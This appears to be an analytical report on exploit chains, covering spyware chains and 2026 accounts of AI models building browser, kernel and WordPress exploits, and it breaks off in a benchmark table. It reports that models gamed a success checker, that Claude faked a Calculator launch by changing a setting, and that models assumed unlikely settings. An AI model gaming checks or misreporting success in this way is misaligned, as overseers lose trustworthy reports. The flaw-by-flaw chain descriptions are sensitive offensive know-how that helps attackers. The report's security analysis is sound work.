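Attackers have to find or buy each zero-day, and they can lose it as soon as someone discovers the attack. According to Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* (2025), the exploit broker Zerodium offered millions in 2019 for full chains against Android phones and iPhones that needed no click and survived a reboot. Like a contest prize, the offer was for a result, regardless of how many flaws the chain used.

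An attacker can lose a whole chain at once if it is discovered. Kaspersky reported the four Triangulation zero-days to Apple, which fixed them. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, tries to delay such losses by sending each target a single-use link through an encrypted messaging app. This gives researchers fewer chances to capture the exploits.

A longer chain is also more likely to break before anyone detects it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance each year that someone else finds a given flaw and gets it fixed. If the flaws are independent, a two-flaw chain has a 64% chance of lasting the year, and a five-flaw chain has a 33% chance. DarkSword's developers ran into this problem when Apple fixed their first browser flaw.

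The incentive is weaker for n-days, since an attacker can't expose a flaw that is already public. According to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), Apple had fixed all the flaws in Coruna by the time Google saw attackers using the kit, but it still worked on phones whose owners hadn't updated them. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, describes a similar case, in which a suspected Russian state group attacked visitors to Mongolian government websites. Patches were already available, and the group's exploits matched those of the spyware companies Intellexa and NSO.

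Exploits also pass from one attacker to another. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using Coruna, then a suspected Russian espionage group, and finally criminals in China who stole cryptocurrency. The later users didn't have to build a chain themselves, so the number of groups using five-link chains is a poor measure of how many could build one.

Real attacks show how many flaws an operator needed and had the resources to use, rather than the most that a skilled team could combine. Contestants, who have different incentives, have built chains of six to eleven flaws.

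### What researchers don't see

All of these counts come from attacks that somebody noticed. Malpedia, a reference site on malicious software, dates Operation Triangulation to 2019 at the latest, so it ran for about four years before Kaspersky found it. Security Affairs' *Operation Triangulation attacks relied on an undocumented hardware feature* explains that the spyware existed only in the phone's memory, so it disappeared when the owner restarted the phone. Otherwise, it removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended the period. Kaspersky, a security company, found the attack because it was monitoring its own network, but most victims would have had little chance of detecting it.

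Google's totals also change as evidence of old attacks emerges. Its April 2025 review counted 98 zero-days for 2023 and 75 for 2024, and its next review raised these to 100 and 78. Charrier and colleagues think the count of browser zero-days was low in 2025 both because defences improved and because attackers got better at hiding. They also expect their count for routers and similar devices to be too low, because these devices rarely run software that could detect an attack.

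It isn't clear whether undetected chains are longer or shorter than known ones. A long chain has more chances to crash something and be noticed, but the attackers with the resources for long chains are probably also the best at hiding their activity.

Partial recovery has a more predictable effect, because it makes a chain look shorter than it was. When Google first encountered Coruna in February 2025, it captured only parts of one chain. It got the complete kit at the end of that year, after criminals had put it on many fake financial websites and, in one case, left a debugging version online. DarkSword may still be incomplete. Its code refers to a function called "startSandworm" that the recovered files don't contain, and Google suspects the name belongs to another exploit. Charrier and colleagues say that in earlier years researchers sometimes found only one flaw from a chain. Part of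 the rise in mobile zero-days, from nine in 2024 to 15 in 2025, came from recovering more complete chains.

An exploit chain may not be the work of one team. In *Intellexa's Predator Exploit Chain*, Frielingsdorf describes a 2023 attack on iPhones that combined zero-days in the browser engine, the kernel and CoreTrust, a part of iOS that checks whether software is approved. According to a passage that Red Hot Cyber quotes, Google believes Intellexa bought its iPhone browser exploits from an outside supplier, because other spyware companies and government-backed attackers used the same underlying code. If so, the number of flaws in that chain reflects what Intellexa could buy and assemble as well as what its staff could find.

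Coruna seems closer to the work of a single author. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote Coruna's kernel exploits and the one used in Operation Triangulation. That "author" could still be a large team, and shared code doesn't show who found the flaws.

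## Claude's chains against browsers and operating systems in 2026

Anthropic reported no exploit chains by Claude in March 2026, but in April it reported chains of four flaws. In October it described an attack on Chrome that also used four. Anthropic also calls two other attacks in the October report chains, though each used only one flaw. Fixes and credits from software makers show that many of the flaws were real, but Anthropic is the only source for most of the other claims, including how little its researchers helped.

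### March: exploits for a browser without its sandbox

Anthropic spent two weeks early in 2026 using its model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 flaws, the first in 20 minutes. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity.

The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws they had reported to Mozilla and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, an exploit had to read and write a file on the target system, as a real attacker might. The model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues call the exploits "crude" and think Firefox's other defences would have stopped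 them.

*Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026), by the same team, describes one of the two exploits and says that Claude was not yet building full chains. The exploit shows how much an attacker can get from one flaw, in this case a mistake that made Firefox's JavaScript engine treat one type of data as another. Claude used the flaw to locate objects in memory and to make the engine accept forged ones. It then used the same kind of confusion to read and write memory, and finally to run its own code. The researchers call this plan an "exploit primitive chain", but it has a depth of one because it uses only one flaw.

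Opus 4.6 also had a lot of help. The team gave it about 350 attempts, various hints about which code to look at, and a test case that already crashed the engine in a useful way. They had to tighten the program that checked for success several times, because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. Five other Claude models failed the same test. Ben Asher and colleagues suspect that this flaw was easier to exploit than the others partly because it didn't require chaining to get past further defences.

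### The Firefox 147 test: 2 exploits and then 181

In April Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. The flaws were in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, and Mozilla had fixed all of them in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. An attacker would still have to turn this partial control into a working exploit.

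The figure of 181 counts Mythos's successful attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Opus 4.6 had found. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports in total, so some of the 181 exploits must use the same flaw. Schneier mistakenly describes the figure as 181 usable attacks made from flaws that Mythos had found.

The target was also only a JavaScript shell, which runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser or its sandbox. The test therefore measures how reliably a model can build one link of a chain from a flaw it already has, and it included no full chains.

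Carlini and colleagues don't give the number of attempts Mythos Preview had. If it had about 350, like Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0.6% to just over 50%. If every link in a chain were as hard as this one, and a model had to build all of them in a single attempt, a two-link chain would succeed about once in 30,000 attempts at 0.6% per link, while a four-link chain would succeed once in 16 at 50%. This calculation is only an illustration, because real links vary in difficulty and a model can retry one while keeping the others. But it makes it less surprising that Anthropic went from no chains to four-flaw chains with one new model.

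Mythos Preview also did much better than Opus 4.6 in another of Anthropic's internal tests, in which the company runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from one to five. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level three. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets, though it made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 starting points to get those ten.

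### April: chains of two to four flaws

In the April report's strongest claim, Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview autonomously wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. They don't name the browser or say what each flaw contributed, because the browser's maker had not yet fixed the flaws.

In some other browser attacks, the model found ways to read and write the browser's memory and combined them into a working exploit without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make the exploit more serious. One exploit became an attack that let a malicious website read data belonging to another site, such as the victim's bank. Another became the attack on the operating system's kernel that may have used five flaws.

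The Linux chains combined two to four flaws each and are described in more detail. In Carlini and colleagues' example, one flaw revealed where the kernel was in memory, another let the model read an important record, and a third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released. The model filled that memory with its own records, so the write changed one of them and gave the attacker full control. This last step is a technique rather than a flaw, so the chain has a depth of three.

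All of these Linux attacks start from an ordinary user account. Mythos Preview also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the kernel's code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layered defences. The model also failed to build a working exploit from a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' systems apart on a cloud provider's computers. That flaw let a customer's system write outside its own memory, so it could have been one link in a chain.

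The April report also describes a test in which researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known memory-corruption flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and the researchers asked it to turn each one into an exploit that would give an ordinary user full control, adding other flaws where needed. More than half of the attempts succeeded, although Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of those needed a second flaw.

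Anthropic describes two of these exploits in detail. Both require a network-administration permission that most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users. Anthropic says it also has equally complex exploits that use zero-days and don't need this permission, but it wasn't ready to publish them in April, so outsiders could examine only the two that do.

### June: from a patch to an exploit

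An AI model might succeed with an old flaw because its training data included an exploit for that flaw. A further test in June reduced this problem. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Anthropic used flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public in January and February, after the models' training data ended.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and the model used them to build eight exploits that could run code. It also built eight "full exploit chains" from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public. These chains gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Some of Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits when the researchers switched off the models' safeguards.

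The word "chain" may not refer to several flaws here. Anthropic reports its successes out of the number of patches, which suggests that each attempt was built around one patched flaw, and "full" seems to describe how far the attacker got. The Windows results are weak evidence of how many flaws the model can combine, although they are good evidence that it can complete an attack on a real operating system.

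### October: four flaws in Chrome

*Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 27 October 2026, describes five "attack chains" built with an unreleased research model. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude ha hackerato Chrome, Safari e Android in pochi secondi*, the researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel. Some read code, some looked for routes to protected data, and others tried to get round the program's restrictions. For software without public source code, the model had tools to work out how the finished program operates.

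The Chrome attack is the clearest example of a chain. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) explains what each of its four flaws achieved:

- A flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, let a web page corrupt the engine's memory.
- A flaw in V8's own inner sandbox let the attack out of that memory and gave it control of the renderer.
- A timing flaw in CacheStorage, which lets websites store files for later use, let the attack read memory it shouldn't have been able to see. This revealed the layout of the more trusted browser process.
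- A flaw in FedCM, a feature for logging in to one website with an account from another, made the browser process use memory it had already released. The attack could then run code outside the sandbox.

The first two flaws gave the attack control of the renderer, and the other two got it out of the sandbox. Each supplied something the attack needed later, so four is a fair count. All four involve access to memory that the program should have protected, so this chain resembles the spyware chains more than the long contest chains of logic flaws.

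The attack worked on a Mac with a standard installation of Chrome, and the victim only had to open the page. It could run programs only with the user's own rights, so controlling the kernel as well would probably have required at least one more flaw.

Four flaws may not have been the minimum needed to open the Calculator from a web page in Chrome. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes a chain that did it with three, which the security company XBOW built with AI agents in August. The two teams may have attacked different versions of the browser, so the comparison isn't exact.

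### Safari and Android: at least two flaws each

In Safari, the model combined several flaws to get full access to the browser process's memory. It then changed a value in that memory to switch off the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. A malicious page could then read the victim's history and cookies and send requests to sites where the victim was logged in. Changing the value used access the model already had, so it doesn't count as a separate flaw. Mynavi News doesn't give the exact number of flaws, so the safest count is at least two.

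The Android attack let someone holding a stolen, locked phone connect to it by USB and copy photos and other personal data without unlocking it. Kumari reports that the model combined weaknesses in Android's open-source components with others in Google Play services, Google's proprietary software for Android phones, and tested the attack on a Pixel 9. This also suggests a depth of at least two, if each weakness counts as a flaw.

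### Windows and Linux: one flaw each

The Windows attack crashes a server, and Punto Informatico says one flaw was enough to do it. The model found the flaw in how the Windows kernel handles QUIC, a protocol that carries some web traffic. An attacker could send a few packets to trigger the crash, and repeat this to keep the server out of service, but couldn't run code or steal data.

The Linux attack is much more serious because it gives an attacker full control of a server over the network, without a password or any action by anyone on the other side. The server must be accepting connections through Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. Punto Informatico reports that the model used the same kernel flaw twice, first to learn the layout of memory and then to take control. According to IT之家's *Claude AI 找漏洞实战*, a Chinese news report, the demonstration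 took 48 minutes to learn a memory address and five to run commands, 53 in total.

Press accounts disagree about whether the Windows and Linux attacks are chains. Mynavi News says that all five attacks combined several flaws or weaknesses in defences, and IT之家 includes configuration weaknesses and timing problems. But Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* lists only one CVE identifier for Windows and one for Linux. A single identifier can cover two flaws, but given Punto Informatico's description as well, one flaw per attack is the best count. Neither attack is therefore an exploit chain by the definition used here.

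| Target | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | The victim opens a web page | Code running outside the sandbox | 4 |
| Safari | The victim opens a web page | Data from other websites | At least 2 |
| Android (Pixel 9) | The locked phone and a USB connection | Photos and other personal data | At least 2 |
| Windows server | Network access to a server that answers HTTP/3 requests | A crash, repeated at will | 1 |
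| Linux server | Network access to a server using Multipath TCP | Full control | 1, used twice |

The Linux attack shows that severity depends little on how many flaws an attack combines. In April, Carlini and colleagues had used Linux to explain why attackers need chains, but here one flaw was enough. Mythos Preview had also failed to exploit any of the network flaws it found in the Linux kernel, whereas the newer work succeeded in exploiting one. The clearest progress on Linux between the two reports was therefore an attack that used fewer flaws and started from farther away. This might reflect a better model or an unusually useful flaw, and we can't tell which from one example.

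### What the 62 Chrome flaws add

All 62 Chrome flaws that received CVE identifiers were rated high or critical, and Google had fixed them by version 156. If the 21 renderer flaws and the 13 sandbox escapes don't overlap, the other 28 belong to neither group.

The model found more flaws than the four it used in the Chrome chain. It had 13 ways out of the sandbox, so if a patch closed one, an attacker could presumably switch to another. That makes the attack more durable without making the chain longer.

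The much larger numbers from Project Glasswing need similar caution. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the project's first update in May. Those are single flaws in many different programs, and most could never be part of the same attack.

### False alarms

Schneier objected in April that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model raised. The May update partly answered this objection. According to Martin Cid Magazine, roughly one in ten of the reported flaws turned out not to be real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that ran its own tests of the model, said the model had a lower false-alarm rate than Cloudflare's human testers.

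A false-alarm rate of one in ten is good for a search tool, but the errors add up across a planned chain. If each of four candidate flaws has a 10% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is false and the plan fails. The model therefore has to test each link, as Anthropic's agents do by running the target program. False alarms add work to the search for a chain, but they don't cast doubt on a chain that has worked against the real target.

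### How far outsiders can check the claims

The best outside evidence comes from the software makers. Mynavi News found that Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude for some of the Chrome fixes. Apple also credited the researchers and Claude for the main Safari flaw, which it fixed in version 26.5.2 of its iPhone and iPad software. Neither company has an obvious reason to credit a competitor's model for flaws that don't exist. But a credit confirms only that a flaw was real, not that it worked with three others in a single exploit or that the model assembled them.

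Anthropic places the Windows flaw in the kernel's handling of QUIC, while the public entry for the same identifier, CVE-2026-33096, lists it under HTTP.sys, the part of Windows that handles web requests. These are probably two labels for the same flaw, because HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, runs over QUIC. The kernel's developers have fixed the Linux flaw, CVE-2026-98432, but some distributions had not adopted the fix when Mynavi News wrote about it.

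The Android attack has the weakest support. Anthropic says Google has fixed it, but Mynavi News notes that The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) couldn't find a matching fix in public records. Google may still have fixed it, since companies sometimes correct flaws without assigning an identifier, as SonicWall did with one of the flaws in its appliance. Until Google confirms the fix, both the attack and the fix rest on Anthropic's account.

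Root.cz notes that nobody has documented an independent repetition of the October tests. Mynavi News explains that Anthropic gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then waits up to 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details. Other researchers could now try to rebuild the published attacks against old versions of the software, which wasn't possible when Anthropic had released only fingerprints of its documents. Success would confirm that the chains work, but not who or what built them.

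An earlier dispute was about whether Mythos Preview was special. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at AISLE, a security company, said freely available models could have detected the same flaws. But AISLE gave those models the sections of code that contained the flaws, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. Experts told Fortune that someone could break a large program into pieces and give each piece to a small model, so the gap in finding flaws may be narrower than Anthropic's account suggests. AISLE's result has little bearing on chains, because a model that sees one piece at a time doesn't have to work out how a flaw in one part of a browser could help exploit a flaw in another.

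### How much did people help?

How much people helped Mythos Preview is the hardest part of the record to assess, and it matters most for any comparison with human teams. In April, Carlini and colleagues said which exploits the model had built after a single instruction and disclosed that staff had helped to extend some of the browser attacks. They also described engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a way to run code on a remote target and had a complete exploit the next morning.

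The October account is vaguer about the human contribution. IT之家 reports that the model found the Chrome flaws and wrote the exploit after the researchers gave it initial prompts. Punto Informatico says that Anthropic describes the human involvement as small, but doesn't explain what the researchers contributed at each stage. Suggesting that a model look for a memory leak in CacheStorage is a large part of the work on that link, even if the suggestion is one sentence long. It is also unclear who decided which flaws to combine, the step that distinguishes building a chain from building four separate exploits.

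Anthropic's own security specialists ran the work behind the published examples, using a model that isn't available to the public. The examples therefore don't support the broad conclusion that Mynavi News attributes to Anthropic, that anyone can now develop exploits like these without human intervention.

Because Anthropic hasn't named the model, nobody can compare the October attacks with published test results for it. The date of the work is also uncertain. IT之家 reports that Microsoft patched the Windows flaw in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At least one of the five attacks therefore relied on a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months before the report appeared, so the five attacks may not show the most that Anthropic's models could do in October.

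## Chains built by people and models together

The human contribution to three exploit chains from 2026 is much better documented than it is for the chains Anthropic describes as largely autonomous. The security company Hacktron built two of them with Claude, one against an old copy of Chrome's engine and one that reached OpenAI employees' accounts. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used an OpenAI model to build the third, which could take over a standard WordPress site. Each chain used two flaws, but the human work ranged from about 20 hours of supervision to what seem to have been three requests.

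### An old Chrome engine inside Discord

Many desktop apps are web pages running in their own copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome from. The app's maker has to update that copy and often does so weeks or months after Google. In April 2026, the copy inside Discord, a chat app, was version 138, nine major versions behind. An attacker could still exploit flaws there that Google had already fixed in Chrome.

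On 15 April Hacktron described an attempt to exploit this. One of its researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a chain from known flaws. The same model had built no chains in Anthropic's Firefox test.

This time it produced one. Hacktron reports that the work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and $2,283 in fees. Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours on it, which he values at $4,000.

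The first flaw in the chain let a web page read and write memory that V8, the JavaScript engine, should have protected. The second let the attack escape V8's inner sandbox, after which it could start the Calculator. Anthropic's October chain against Chrome begins with the same two kinds of flaw.

Pedhapati first let Claude choose the flaws. It read the fixes Google had made between versions 138 and 147 and picked flaws that looked easy to exploit. Over 22 sessions it tried 27 approaches that failed, and this search used most of the tokens. Pedhapati knew how to exploit one of the flaws that Claude couldn't, but neither of them could exploit another. Eventually he chose the flaws himself. The first was one that Claude's earlier work had convinced him was usable, though Claude hadn't identified it as easier than the others. He took the second from Chromium's public bug tracker and told Claude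 to combine the two.

Claude did almost all the technical work after that. The first flaw had no public exploit, so the model worked from the record of Google's fix and had a working exploit after about a day. The full chain took four days. Pedhapati says he never used the debugger and never explained V8 or any exploitation technique to the model.

His role was larger than the "purely operational" one he describes. When Claude got stuck on something he didn't understand, he had to study that part of the engine, find where the model had gone wrong and guide it forward. He repeatedly had to make it check its guesses against the code. At one point Claude opened the Calculator by changing a setting so that a page could start programs directly. Someone who didn't know what a real exploit looks like might have accepted this as a success.

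According to the technical notes, which Claude wrote, the second link follows a bug report by Seunghyun Lee, a researcher outside the experiment.

Hacktron sells a security product that it advertises as working without human intervention, so it has a commercial reason to make models look capable. Its account is more believable because it includes a long list of Claude's failures despite that incentive. But the 20-hour figure is one person's estimate, and Pedhapati doesn't say how many times he stepped in.

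### Two flaws or three?

Pedhapati picked Discord because its main window had no outer sandbox. He checked four other apps on his computer that contain the same engine (Notion, Cursor, Slack and Claude Desktop), and all had the sandbox switched on. He would have needed a third flaw to escape the sandbox in any of those.

Slack's copy of Chromium was six versions older than Discord's, but an attack on it still required one more flaw. The number of flaws needed here depended more on whether the app's maker had switched on a barrier than on how out of date the software was.

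The two chains against the Samsung phone in 2017 also showed that chain depth is a poor measure of skill, but different teams built them using different methods. In this comparison the attacker, the model and the engine all stay the same, and the required depth rises from two to three because of a decision by the app's maker. The deeper chain for Slack therefore doesn't show that Pedhapati and Claude were more skilled when they attacked it.

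They didn't attack it, though. Pedhapati says that all of these apps had known sandbox escapes that could in theory be exploited, but that he had run out of patience. He is about 60% confident that someone could break into Claude Desktop for a few thousand dollars. So the comparison shows how many flaws each target required, but not whether this pair could have managed the third.

The count of two also assumes that the attacker's code is already running in Discord's window. A real attacker would need a third flaw, in Discord's website, to get it there, and Pedhapati didn't look for one. An attack on the sandboxed apps would probably also need some way to deliver the code. The target in Claude's notes is a test build of Chrome 138 that loaded the attack page from the same computer. Its outer sandbox was presumably off, since neither flaw would have broken it. The result isn't a full chain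 by the definition used here, although Hacktron calls it one, because it doesn't begin where a real attacker would.

Missing sandboxes aren't unusual. Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog* describes how another Hacktron researcher found that PostHog, a company that analyses how people use websites, took screenshots using Chromium with its sandbox turned off. The researcher had Claude write an exploit for a known V8 flaw and used it to run code on PostHog's live systems, with access to its database.

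### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Hacktron's second chain had a much more valuable target. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published in September, explains how Jaiswal, Pedhapati and their colleague Rahul Maini chained two flaws on 25 July to take over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. They reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after the first discovery.

The first flaw was in libheif, a widely used library for reading the picture format that iPhones produce. OpenAI's public help forum ran on Discourse, another company's forum software, which passed uploaded pictures to this library. A malicious picture could corrupt the library's memory and give the attacker control of the forum. The second flaw was in how OpenAI had set up its single sign-on, which lets people use one login for several services. This flaw let an attacker who controlled the forum take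 over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in there.

At least one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code. The researchers used that connection to propose a harmless change, so they could prove they had access without reading anything sensitive. The connection was working as intended, so it does not count as a flaw, and the chain has a depth of two.

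Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, explains that libheif's developers had already fixed the flaw in the library but hadn't treated it as a security problem, so the version of Linux the forum ran on still included the old code. Unlike a zero-day, the flaw was already known, but nobody had warned users about it.

According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, the researchers first tried to build the libheif exploit with Claude Opus 4.8, which failed over several sessions. Anthropic released Opus 5 the same day. The researchers then ran an agent on the new model in a loop against their own copy of Discourse, and it had a working exploit within a few hours.

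That is close to a controlled comparison, since the people, flaw and target were the same. But the researchers had learned something from the failed sessions, and TechRadar doesn't say whether they had also run Opus 4.8 in a loop. The comparison also covers only one link of the chain.

The whole attack took the agent a few days and the researchers "just a few hours of human time". TechRadar also gives a cost of under $3,000, but that covers two months of research in which the three researchers tried the libheif flaw against many companies, including Slack, Zoom and Meta.

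Trent objects to headlines that credit Claude with the attack. In his view, the model helped write the memory-corruption exploit, while people chose the target, noticed how the forum handled pictures and used the login flaw. His account of who did what seems accurate, but the researchers already had their target and flaw and were still stuck until a better model came out. They might eventually have written the exploit by hand, though not necessarily within three days.

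OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty. It later added that its bounty programme had excluded tests against the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side. The bounty therefore covered the link that, by Trent's account, people contributed, not the one that Claude exploited.

### Two flaws and many gadgets in WordPress

In July 2026 Kues used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to find a way for anyone on the internet to take over a standard WordPress site without logging in. By most estimates, more than 500 million websites run on WordPress. Kues describes how he did it in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026).

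The chain starts with a WordPress feature that lets visitors bundle several requests into one. The first flaw was that WordPress could match a request with the wrong safety check, so it might check the request under one set of rules and carry it out under another. The second flaw allowed SQL injection, because a function could copy text from a request directly into a database query. This was normally harmless because the checks rejected such text first. Together, the two flaws let an outsider read the site's database.

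That wasn't enough to take over the site, because WordPress stores passwords in a scrambled form. Sol spent several more hours finding ordinary WordPress features to misuse. It used them to forge posts in the site's temporary memory, turn those posts into real database entries, briefly gain the administrator's permissions, and replay the original request with those permissions. The replay created a new administrator account. Administrators can install plug-ins, so the attacker could then run any code.

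Kues calls some of these features gadgets, and they don't count as flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* and PentesterLab (2026) both count two flaws. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) likewise describes a validation flaw that an attacker can chain with an SQL injection, so two is the best count.

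Like Glazunov's 2012 attack on Chrome, the WordPress chain doesn't corrupt memory. Google's total of 14 for Glazunov's attack included quirks and missing protections as well as flaws. Kues's write-up describes five WordPress features that the exploit misuses after the injection, so Google's method would give the WordPress chain a total of about seven, rather than the two reported in the trade press. The gap between 14 and two therefore reflects different counting methods as much as different attackers.

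### How much of the WordPress chain was the model's work?

The model, Sol, did nearly all of the technical work. Kues chose WordPress, gave Sol a clean copy of its source code and told it to use up to four agents for at least six hours. Sol reported finding the injection. Kues wasn't fully convinced, so he set up a fresh WordPress site and asked Sol to steal the administrator's email address. It did so in a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control, and about four hours later Sol had the rest of the chain.

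The whole process took just over ten hours and used about $25 worth of Kues's subscription. He spent the next day working out what the model had done.

His first request, however, was long and skilfully written. He adapted it from a prompt that OpenAI had published after Sol reportedly solved a famous mathematical problem. He told the model to pursue several approaches at once, have some agents challenge the others' findings, and keep going if the first ideas failed. Kues also removed the code's change history and told the model not to search the internet for hints. He named 11 areas to explore, and the chain used at least three of them (error handling, built-in routes and caching). The list doesn't seem to have been much of a hint, because it was so broad.

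*AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, singles out one of Kues's conditions as especially valuable. He required an attack that worked on a typical live site, because he had found that models otherwise satisfy a request by assuming unlikely settings. Kues ruled out this kind of cheating in advance, while Pedhapati had to catch it during the work. That may partly explain why Kues had to intervene so rarely, although he was also using a newer model on a very different target.

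Kues is certain that no researcher could have found and completed this chain in ten hours without AI, and he doubts that one could have done it even if given the first flaw. He is well placed to judge, but his claim is only about speed. He doesn't say that people couldn't build such a chain without AI. Hacktron and another security company, Calif, independently reproduced the chain within days, which confirmed that it works.

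TrustedSec thinks Sol's advantage was persistence. In its view, Sol didn't invent a new kind of attack but kept trying combinations long after a person would have moved on. PentesterLab similarly suggests that agents may produce chains that used to require several specialists, because they can keep exploring distant parts of a program at little extra cost. That would be a reason to expect longer chains from machines. In this case, though, persistence mostly produced a longer sequence of gadgets, and the number of flaws stayed at two.

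It is also a single success. TrustedSec points out that someone else could give the same model the same code and get nothing.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

One way to assign credit is to ask what would have happened without each participant. Sol would not have been looking at WordPress without Kues, who probably would not have had the chain that week, if ever, without Sol. Because both were necessary, this test gives each full credit for the attack and doesn't produce a percentage split.

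Whether a person or a model gets credit for a chain also depends on which part of the work counts as the achievement. For the Discord chain, Pedhapati decided which flaws to combine, and Claude wrote the exploit that combined them. For WordPress, Sol did both.

These efforts also relied on work by people who did not take part. Claude learned where to look from Google's fixes, Lee had published a method for the second link, and Kues borrowed most of his prompt from OpenAI. Human teams also build on other people's work, and their totals are not reduced for it.

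Credit is even harder to divide when one chain continues another. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* describes a second chain that starts where Kues's ends and takes over the machine hosting the site. Calif built it with Codex in under an hour and estimates that a skilled person would usually need a few weeks. Together, the two would form a deeper chain that combines work from two companies and at least two AI systems.

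### What a report should state

Recording who did each part of the work would be more useful than labelling a chain "human" or "AI". The record should include at least who chose the target, who found each flaw, who combined the flaws and how often a person intervened. The three cases have the same depth but differ on nearly all of these points.

| | Discord's engine | OpenAI accounts | WordPress |
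|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
| Who chose the target | Researcher | Researchers | Researcher |
| Who found the flaws | Outsiders, who had already reported them | Researchers, though libheif's developers had already fixed one | Model |
| Who decided to join them | Researcher | Researchers | Model |
| Who wrote the exploit code | Model | Model, at least for the libheif flaw | Model |
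| Human involvement | About 20 hours | A few hours | Three reported requests |

The last row shows why the number of interventions isn't enough to show how much people helped. Restarting a stuck session takes a moment and requires little knowledge of browsers. Telling Claude which flaw to use may have taken no longer, but it ended a search that had used most of the budget. So a report should include what people told the model, or at least the messages that changed its approach.

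A published account of a chain should also include the number of failed runs, including runs on targets the researchers gave up on. Readers learn far more about Opus 4.6 from Pedhapati's 27 failed approaches than from his one success. Kues gives no comparable figure for Sol, but he prints his main prompt in full, so other researchers can run it several times and see how often it finds anything.

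## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: what tests built on single flaws show

Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, count failed attempts as well as successes. Like Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, both give a model a flaw that somebody else found and measure what the model can do with it. They are good evidence that the strongest models can turn one flaw into a working exploit, but much weaker evidence about chains, because neither records how many flaws a successful exploit used.

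### Sixteen abilities from one flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that Google had already fixed. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the fix and debugging tools. It doesn't get a separate example input that triggers the flaw, although many of the fixes include a test that triggers it.

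An attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each with a round of thinking and a tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because prices and speeds vary so much between companies. Each model gets three attempts at each flaw, and its score counts everything it achieved in any of them.

A program checks the model's work for 16 abilities in five tiers, of which Tier 1 is the hardest.

| Tier | Abilities | What the model has to show |
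|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the faulty function and the faulty lines |
| 4 | 3 | Its input causes a detectable error, such as a crash that the fixed version avoids |
| 3 | 4 | It can locate and forge objects, and read and write memory, inside V8's own sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can work out where things are in memory, and read and write memory outside that sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program, and run code of its own |

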